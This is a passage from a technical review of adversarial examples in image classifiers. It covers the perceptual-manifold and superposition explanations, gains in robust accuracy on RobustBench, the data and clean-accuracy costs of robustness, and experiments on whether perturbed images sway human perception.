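| Standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, with the threshold lowered to 80%, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call such a gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

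A simple model shows why a high dimension could make a class easy to reach. Suppose the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the space of images. The expected squared distance to it from another random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, two random values between 0 and 1 have an expected squared difference of 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance in the other directions, if the point is beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For D = 3,072, the first term falls from about 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060.

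With the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, the total squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance itself is then still about 7, roughly four times the 1.74 that the usual budget allows. The model explains why a higher dimension brings a class closer, but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from a standard one to some of the most robust on RobustBench. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach them. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

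The same gap appeared in CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text instead of assigning it to one of a fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues treated all images with a similarity above 0.6 as the class. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against short descriptions of them. For "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was above 135,000, and a string of meaningless letters gave about the same value. Training on a large and varied dataset evidently did not remove the gap. But the result for meaningless letters means the measure may reflect how the samples were made more than what CLIP learned about bedrooms.

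### What do these dimensions measure?

Starting every search from random noise could strongly affect the participation ratio. A million CIFAR-10-sized images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, and the standard network's value is about 3,060. A small change to noise is enough to make this network label it confidently, so the samples may retain the spread of their starting points. They still belong to the manifold, and classifying noise as a cat with high confidence is still a failure. But the ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not how much volume the manifold fills.

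Salvatore and colleagues started some searches from photographs, and the distances to the manifold closely tracked those from noise. This supports their claim about distance, but they did not check the dimension of the resulting samples, which could be lower because photographs vary much less than noise.

In the strict mathematical sense, these manifolds all have the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously, so an image above the 90% threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. Similarly, people still see a cat after a faint change to any of the pixels. The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes a collection of photographs, not every image that a person would confidently call a cat, so it cannot be compared directly with the figure for networks.

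A 90% threshold leaves out most of the photographs that a robust network classifies correctly, because the network typically gives the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70% on those images. Standard networks often give it 95% or more. Some of the difference in dimension might come from this.

Even if the dimensions are accurate, the correlation does not show that a high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training could produce both robustness and a lower dimension. It moves decision boundaries away from images, so noise has to change more before a robust network confidently labels it, and the resulting images may share more features. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. A better test would do this without adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy.

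A high dimension also does not rule out substantial robustness. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43.21%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The frog value is almost as high as that of a standard network with no robust accuracy.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is an explanation based on the geometry inside the network. A layer with 80 dimensions can store only 80 features in perpendicular directions, but many more if their directions overlap slightly. This works because most features are absent from any one image, so they rarely interfere much.

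Suppose such a layer stores 400 features, spread as evenly as possible. Two of them then typically overlap by about 0.1, so changing one by 1 changes the reading of the other by about 0.1. If an attacker could shift each of the other 399 features by 0.05 in whichever direction raises the reading for "frog", that reading would rise by 399 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 2, which is twice the effect of a frog feature at full strength. If the directions were random, the reading would typically change by only about 0.1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

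Elhage and colleagues found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small toy networks became much easier to attack as superposition appeared. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition in small networks changed their robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. Stevinson and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that attacks exploit the particular way features overlap, both in toy networks and in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

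The researchers controlled superposition directly in the small networks, so those experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation across already trained networks. The evidence for real classifiers is weaker because nobody has a complete list of their features, so superposition can only be measured indirectly. Superposition cannot be the only cause, since Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for networks with no hidden layers, which have no internal features to overlap.

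### Which explanations compete?

The explanations disagree mainly about whether adversarial examples are avoidable. If concentration of measure set the limit for photographs, no classifier could become much more robust without making fewer ordinary errors. The other explanations attribute adversarial examples to the network or its training, so a different network could in principle avoid them. The MNIST measurements, adversarial training and human vision all favour these other explanations at the perturbation sizes researchers normally use.

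The tilted-boundary and non-robust-feature explanations are compatible if the direction of low variance helps to predict the label. Giving that direction a large weight can then improve accuracy, even though an attacker can easily reverse an image's position along it. The explanations conflict if the tilt comes only from overfitting, because the direction would not help to classify new photographs. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues shows that some perturbations contain useful patterns. Nakkiran's network became fragile by memorising wrong labels, so overfitting can produce adversarial examples too.

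Superposition could be one way a network mixes useful features with fragile ones, and the linear argument describes how small effects add up in either case. Salvatore and colleagues instead claim that the high dimension of perceptual manifolds is the fundamental origin of adversarial examples. They argue that reliance on non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole manifold shrinks in robust networks. But removing tilted boundaries, fragile features or superposition could also shrink the manifold, and the correlation across 18 networks cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

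## How robust have classifiers become, and at what cost?

The most robust networks now classify about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44% for the first PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. All the robust networks in this table use adversarial training.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Standard training, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.00% |
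| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra pictures and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Pictures from a better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More generated pictures and a larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse, a change made after training | 93.6% | 75.28% |
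| 2025 | A vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The scores up to 2020 come from RobustBench's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The page also lists 53.42% for a PGD-trained network with early stopping, so the second gain did not require TRADES. Most of the later gains came from more training images.

### Why robustness takes more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) argued that a classifier can need far more examples to be robust than to be accurate. They studied two artificial classes of examples, which they made by adding random noise to a fixed list of d numbers, θ for one class and −θ for the other.

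Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4, and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.5. A single labelled example from the first class can serve as the weights, w, of a linear classifier. New examples from that class then score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so the classifier is almost never wrong. But w is mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit every noisy weight. The attacker can lower the score by up to 0.5 × ‖w‖₁, or about 16,500, which is enough to fool the classifier nearly every time.

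Averaging 16 labelled examples reduces the noise in w from 4 to 1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 5,800, so the classifier withstands almost every attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method avoids the need for extra examples. When the noise is about as large as a classifier built from one example can tolerate, the number needed for robustness grows roughly as √d.

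The extra examples don't need human labels. In this case, the classifier built from one labelled example could label 15 more, and the average of all 16 would be robust. Carmon and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, then tested it on photographs. They used a standard network to label 500,000 more pictures and trained a robust network on these and CIFAR-10. The robust network scored 59.53%.

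*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a fairer measure of the benefit of extra pictures because it compares two networks of the same design, a WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, each 16 times the basic width). Extra pictures raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. Network size mattered less, since the smaller WideResNet-28-10 still reached 62.76% robust accuracy with extra pictures.

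### Generated training images

Gowal and colleagues showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that the extra pictures could come from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. With 100 million generated images, a small ResNet-18 scored 58.50%, close to the score of Carmon and colleagues' much larger network. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang and colleagues used a better diffusion model and up to 50 million images, and reached 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16.

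Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on generated images instead of photographs, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images in the training data while keeping the network and training length fixed. Under 40-step PGD, accuracy was 56.85% with CIFAR-10 photographs alone, 73.77% with a 90% share of generated images, and 73.56% with generated images alone. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers tested the final weights instead of stopping early. Robust overfitting would have hurt the network trained only on photographs much more than the others, because it saw the same 50,000 images 1,000 times.

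### Transformers and changes outside training

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how strongly each patch should influence the others. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, slightly above Wang's WideResNet, with about a third as many parameters (weights). A larger transformer reached 72.17%, and the smaller one reached 72.52% when trained three times as long. Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs produced the score of 74.97%. The new design therefore helped a little, and most of the remaining improvement came from size and longer training.

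The leaderboard's highest score comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network that Bartoldson and colleagues had already trained, without changing its weights. It adds a step before each activation function that replaces values close to a channel's mean with the mean itself, where a channel is one of a layer's feature maps. If the mean is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.05, a value of 0.53 becomes 0.50, while 0.60 stays the same. This is meant to remove small variations that carry little information but that an attacker could use. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

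This gain of 1.6 points is less certain than the gains from data. The added step is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero, and zero gradients made several defences look robust in their original tests when they were not. AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients, which reduces but does not remove the risk that the gain is overstated.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) claimed second place under AutoAttack with 74.32% accuracy. Their network adds random noise to each image and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges. Accuracy fell to 73.00% under the version of AutoAttack that averages over randomness, which is the more relevant test for this network. On clean images, its accuracy was 90.12%. A network of the same design without the noise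 and filter scored about three points higher, but it had trained on more generated images.

MeanSparse also holds the leaderboard's best ImageNet score for perturbations of up to 4/255. It raised the robust accuracy of Swin-L, a large transformer, from 59.56% to 62.12%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives this network's clean accuracy as 78.80%. It also notes that the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the best published result.

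### How far could larger networks and datasets go?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, as in TRADES. E′ is a floor that neither a larger network nor more images can lower. It depends on image quality, which they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that is 0 for a perfect match:

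E′ = E × (1 + FID)^0.16  and  B′ = B × (1 + FID)^−0.28

The fitted constants were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A separate straight-line fit converts the loss into accuracy under a strong PGD attack, which is typically about one point higher than under AutoAttack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

For a network with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million images from their best generator (FID 1.65), the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, giving a loss of 0.73 and a predicted accuracy of 71%. Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger would require a hundred times the training computation and raise the predicted accuracy to only about 76%.

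With an unlimited network size and unlimited data from the same generator, the loss would level off at 0.56 and accuracy at about 84%. The predicted plateau near 90% assumes perfect generated images, which would lower the minimum loss to 0.48. Even with such images, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

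The formula worked well at the scale of the experiments, and it predicted results for two generators that had not been used to fit it. It also implied that earlier networks were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a 79-million-parameter network on more images. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for Wang's 267-million-parameter network, which used the same amount of training computation.

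Predictions at 10³⁰ operations are much less reliable, because they extrapolate by nearly a factor of a billion. A second formula from the same experiments has a floor of 0.52 for perfect images, which gives a plateau of about 87%. All the networks were WideResNets, so a different design or training method could have a different floor. The formula mainly suggests that scaling up the same methods will bring slow progress.

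### Images that no longer fit their labels

The floor might partly reflect a fault in the benchmark. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog, a network that labels it "dog" is right, but the benchmark counts that label as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked images, and the three people then classified the originals.

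The people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, some 25 percentage points fewer than for the originals. Assuming they would have labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this calculation.

A direct count gave a lower figure. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The remaining invalid images had become too unclear to recognise.

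Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The network's remaining 1,902 errors are on images that still fit their labels, so most of its original errors were real. The benchmark can still show that today's networks are far from human performance, but a classifier that labels images as people do might be unable to score 95% on it.

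The corrected score may be too high, because AutoAttack stops once it has fooled the network, and a different perturbation within the same budget might have fooled it without spoiling the image. The 96.46% does not measure worst-case human robustness, because the images were designed to fool a network rather than people.

The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, and three colleagues are a small and unrepresentative group, so the finding is not a fixed correction for other scores on the leaderboard. Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looked partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in training, but the network was still trained to label it a horse.

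### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without a standard network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel added this comparison for 186 robust networks on RobustBench. The table gives their average shortfall in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Compared with the best standard network | Compared with the same or a similar design | Same design only |
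|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best standard network mixes the effect of adversarial training with the effects of different designs and training data. Matching the design is fairer, but Bunzel found published accuracies for the same design for only 90 of the 184 networks he matched. He used a related design for the other 94. For instance, he compared the WideResNet-70-16 with a WideResNet-40-8, which has far fewer layers and half the width.

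At least one of these substitutions seems to be a mistake. Bunzel compares the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, with a similar standard network that scores 95.34%, and reports a gap of 20.21 points. But 95.34% is the accuracy he gives for that design on CIFAR-10. A standard WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than six points. The CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 is therefore probably too high.

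All 30 ImageNet comparisons use the same design, so the 8.5-point figure is more reliable. But Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published networks instead of training both kinds under the same conditions. Many of those accuracies come from an older training recipe, and a newer one might widen the gap. On CIFAR-10, many robust networks had extra training images that the standard ones lacked, so the measured loss in accuracy may be too small.

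The loss of clean accuracy in robust networks on CIFAR-10 has shrunk over time. The robust networks from 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2023 averaged 93.16%. The transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 95.76%, higher than the 94.78% of RobustBench's standard network but below the 99.50% of the best standard network in Bunzel's comparison.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Bunzel cites Tsipras and colleagues for the view that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent. They proved this for an artificial dataset in which the most accurate classifier has to use fragile features. The proof doesn't establish whether the same is true of photographs.

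Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between images from different classes. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair was about 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier could therefore give each training image's correct label to everything within about 0.10 of it without assigning two labels to the same image, and so be perfectly accurate on the training images and perfectly robust at 8/255. Distances between test and training images from different classes were similar.

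Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods. These methods either fail to keep the network's output stable around each image, or keep it stable around the training images but not around new ones.

Their measurements rule out a conflict between the labels in the dataset, but don't show that anyone can learn the ideal classifier from the training images alone. The obvious method is to give each new image the label of the closest training image. When distance is measured between raw pixels, this method gets well under half of the CIFAR-10 test images right.

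The distances were also measured only between pictures in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues found about 280 test images that, after AutoAttack changed them by at most 8/255, most of their human classifiers put in the same wrong class as the network. For some images, then, a change within the budget must be enough to make people see a different class, even though the nearest photograph of another class is much further away. This limits how high robust accuracy can go, but it affects only about 3% of the test set, so it cannot explain most of the present gap.

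The effect of extra data is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Extra images raised both the clean and robust accuracy of the WideResNet-70-16 by several points, as expected from Schmidt and colleagues' argument. Some trade-off remains when the dataset is fixed. When Wu and colleagues raised the TRADES robustness weight from 2 to 3, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 94.35% and robust accuracy rose by only 0.09 points. Raising the weight further lowered both. The evidence so far better supports a trade-off that depends heavily on data and method than one inherent in photographs.

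### Attacks that training did not include

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. In rotation tests by Engstrom and colleagues, for example, ℓ∞ training gave CIFAR-10 networks almost no protection. Stalder and colleagues note that adversarial training can even make a network more vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also excludes attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, such as the 20-pixel attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). Changing a single pixel value from black to full brightness is about 32 times the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits and reported failures that a test with one norm would miss.

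Training on every kind of perturbation may not solve this, because two kinds of robustness can conflict, as Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They used a version of the Tsipras dataset, where an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the many weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker is limited by the total size of its changes. With a limit of 2, it can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but barely move the average of 10,000 weak features.

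Suppose an example has a positive strong feature and mostly negative weak ones. It could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. A classifier must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one. No classifier can therefore resist both attacks on this dataset, although it can resist either one alone. The proof does not show how severe the conflict is for photographs.

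Noise and filtering do not depend on a particular attack, so they might protect more broadly. Stalder and colleagues found large gains against ℓ2 attacks and against perturbations above 8/255, although they had trained their network on neither. When they used an attack designed to get around the filter, the unusually large gains against larger perturbations disappeared, and only a smaller improvement remained. They suspect that the filter had been masking gradients.

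## Do images made to fool networks also sway people?

Researchers cannot run a gradient attack on a person, so they make adversarial images using networks and test whether those images also sway people. Images that fool many different networks are more likely to fool another network, so they are also the best candidates for swaying people.

### A glimpse of a perturbed cat

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ImageNet networks at once. They took many small gradient steps on the networks' combined output and kept only the images that fooled all ten. They put a layer in front of each network to blur the image away from its centre, as the human eye does. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see something was wrong with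 the picture, but with enough time they generally still recognised the original object.

Thirty-eight people took part. Each image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns. The person then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. People make some mistakes even on clean photographs when they see them so briefly, which makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect.

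Any perturbation this large hides some detail, so a rise in errors alone would not show that its pattern mattered. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation to its image upside down. The flipped version has the same size and values but no longer lines up with the image. On two networks that the attack had not used, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, and the flipped ones at most 1.5%.

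People made more errors with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Each person did up to three of the tasks, giving 91 combinations of person and task. Accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in 61 of them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who included these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, so the average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

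One weakness of the flipped control is that a perturbation that lines up with the picture may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers something else. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time on the cat and dog images, the error rate was still 13.5% with the original perturbations and 8.9% with the control. The researchers acknowledged that hidden detail might explain some of the effect.

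Another test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem because neither answer is correct. For example, they might perturb a photograph of an airplane towards "dog", by up to 40 out of 255, and ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. An airplane has no cat or dog details to hide, so a perturbation that only spoiled the picture would favour neither answer. People chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three tasks. The bias was statistically significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

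### Why a forced choice can reveal a hidden bias

A perturbation can influence people's choices without changing what they say they see. Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives a person 10 units of evidence for "omelette" and none for "cat", and a perturbation adds 0.05 units for "cat". The person will still say "omelette" every time they are asked what the picture shows.

Now suppose the person sees two copies of the photograph, one with the perturbation and one without, and has to pick the more cat-like. The evidence for "omelette" is the same in both, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the comparison has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the person will pick the perturbed copy about 52% of the time. Over 10,000 choices, they would pick it about 200 times more than expected by chance, which is four times the typical random variation of 50.

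With a score of 52%, most people may have seen no difference and guessed, so the score does not mean that 2% of them saw a cat. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that adds a "Cannot tell" button to the class labels, because without one, researchers cannot separate recognition from lucky guesses. The button makes sense for testing what people can recognise, but it would suit a search for tiny biases less well, since unsure people would press it and the bias would disappear from the data.

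### Two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues used this kind of comparison with much smaller perturbations, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, which they made using six ImageNet networks. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a named class. Each person made 96 such choices online, plus eight with an obvious answer to check that they were paying attention.

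| The two versions of the photograph | People | Choices that followed the perturbation, all sizes (95% interval) | Cohen's d at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 53–55% | 0.18 |
| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% | 0.20 |
| An object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% | 0.18 |

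The experiments also used classes not shown in the table, such as dogs, birds and bottles. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation and was present even at 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet.

Sharpening alone could explain the result in the first row, since a perturbation that sharpens a picture of a cat could make it look more cat-like. Mirroring the perturbation, as in the second row, keeps its size and values the same but may change how visible it is. In a separate check, people judged the unmirrored versions more distorted, although the researchers found no sign that distortion had guided the original choices.

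The third comparison is the most convincing because people answered two different questions about the same pair of pictures, and their answers changed with the question. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or stranger picture would choose it whether the question was about cats or trucks. The drawback is that people may differ in how they interpret a question like "which of these omelettes looks more like a cat?"

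The effect on people was far smaller than on networks. At 2/255, people followed the perturbation in 52% of the choices in this third experiment, while a network not used to make the images did so in 85.3%. The perturbations biased people's comparisons, but people still made few mistakes when classifying single images, even at 16/255.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to predict a network's mistakes. Their first experiment used 48 of the evolved patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. About 200 people saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from another pattern, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

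Zhou and Firestone ran seven more experiments, with about 200 people each (400 in one), varying the images and the choices. In one of the experiments, people were asked "What is this?" and agreed with the network about as often as those who were trying to think like a machine. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance, which was above 80% every time.

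Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure reveals little about how much people agree with the machine. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person choosing labels at random would match the machine once on average. Yet a person with two matches counted as agreeing, and a person with one counted as half a person agreeing. This rule would count about 45% of people choosing at random as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

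| Images | What people chose between | Chance | People above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label and a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first and second choices | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Television-like static | 8 images for one label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 other digits | 11.1% | 89% | 16.0% |
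| Photographs with one altered corner | Network's label and a random one | 50% | 87% | 73.5% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | Network's label and a random one | 50% | 83% | 59.6% |

Overall agreement between people and the network was always above chance, as Zhou and Firestone had claimed, but it was often weak. When people had 48 labels to choose from, nobody matched the network on as many as half the patterns. Much of the agreement came from a few patterns, such as one that looked like a chain-link fence, and agreement on 21 of the 48 patterns was at or below chance.

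Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this on ten of the patterns, with 200 people and four labels for each. One pattern, which AlexNet labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. Half the people chose between "volcano" and three random labels, and the other half between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all fit an orange curve. Across the ten patterns, agreement was 49.8% with random labels but only 28.5% with competing ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. AlexNet was over 99% confident with all thousand ImageNet labels available.

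In four further experiments, also with 200 people each, agreement depended heavily on the images. For the same ten classes, agreement was well above chance for the patterns that other people had judged most like the class, and below chance for those judged least like it. It was at chance for static that the researchers generated themselves with a gradient attack.

The last experiment used 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still chose that label less often than chance when the other labels also fitted the image. The low agreement was partly a result of the design, because the researchers used other people's descriptions of the same patterns to help choose the competing labels. But the experiment does show that many networks can assign a label with near certainty even when people find another label more fitting.

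Zhou and Firestone doubted that people would see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice. They argued that human eyesight may be too limited to detect such faint perturbations, so missing them would reveal little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and networks, since one algorithm produced some patterns that people could match to labels and some that they could not. Networks also misclassify objects in unusual poses or colours, which people can see clearly.

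### Shared sensitivity or faint shapes?

Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in photographs. If so, some of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described may weakly affect human vision too. Alternatively, the perturbations may contain faint pieces of the target class, such as an edge or a patch of fur, which people recognize as they would a faint drawing.

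Several results support the explanation that people see faint shapes in the perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up or strengthened the edges of objects and changed the objects' texture. One perturbed picture of a cat looked dog-like even on long viewing, but less so when they used fewer networks to compute the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues also required their perturbations to work when the image was rotated, shrunk or shifted. Both methods select for patterns that still work when the network or viewpoint changes, and these may be more visible than an ordinary PGD perturbation made for one network.

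An experiment with 396 people supports this reading. It compared perturbations of 16/255 made with vision transformers and with convolutional networks. People chose the transformers' versions as more like the target class 60% to 63% of the time. These perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for the image with more edges tended to grow with the difference in edges between the two images. The correlation was only 0.16, however, so edges explain at most a small part of the preference.

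The bias at 2/255 is the best evidence that people are sensitive to something subtler than recognisable shapes, because such shapes are harder to draw with changes that small. Veerabadran and colleagues also found no evidence that more noticeable perturbations had a stronger effect. But they judged noticeability by a standard measure of how much an image has changed, which does not indicate whether the change resembles part of a cat.

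People preferred the unmirrored version to the mirrored control, which suggests that the perturbation works by altering edges and textures already in the photograph. If it had instead drawn a complete, faint cat across an omelette, people should have had little reason to prefer either version, because a mirrored cat still looks like a cat. The alterations could still be faint visible shapes.

The results with evolved patterns are less relevant to this question because the patterns are plainly visible. Those results show that people can use a colour or a curve to choose a label without recognising an object. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* raises the question of whether people who could recognise the networks' features would use them in their own categories. In the experiments with small perturbations, people went on classifying most of the images correctly, so they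 hardly used those features.

Newer studies have tested people on other kinds of images, so they are not replications. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images generated to leave networks undecided between two classes, such as a frog and a turtle. Adjusting a network to people's answers as a group improved its predictions by about 4%, and adjusting it to individuals improved them by about 2%. People evidently differ on ambiguous pictures, which an average bias of a few points can conceal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested people on images made with adversarially trained networks.

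A more direct way to separate the two explanations would be to show people each perturbation alone, with its contrast raised, and ask them to name the target class. If the bias came only from perturbations whose target class people could name, faint shapes would be enough to explain it. If the bias were just as strong for the other perturbations, people would have to be responding to something they cannot recognise even at higher contrast.

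## Do adversarially trained networks see more as people do?

Perturbations made with standard networks affect people's judgements of an image only slightly, while those made with adversarially trained networks have much stronger effects, and people can often recognise what they depict. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that adversarial training brings a network closer to human vision, though direct comparisons of how people and these networks classify the same images only partly support this.

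### Gradients with visible outlines

The input gradient has one entry per pixel value, so researchers can display it as a picture in which the strongest colours mark the pixels that affect the loss most. When Tsipras and colleagues did this, the gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. Gradients that follow visible features are called perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues only rescaled the values and clipped the extreme ones, whereas earlier methods needed much more processing to get a recognisable picture from a standard network.

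They then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. The ℓ2 budget rose from 0.314 in training to 4.7 in the attack for the robust CIFAR-10 network, and from 1 to 40 for Restricted ImageNet. Attacking a standard network this way produced a noisy version of the original picture, while attacking a robust one produced visible features of another class, and the result could often pass for a picture of that class.

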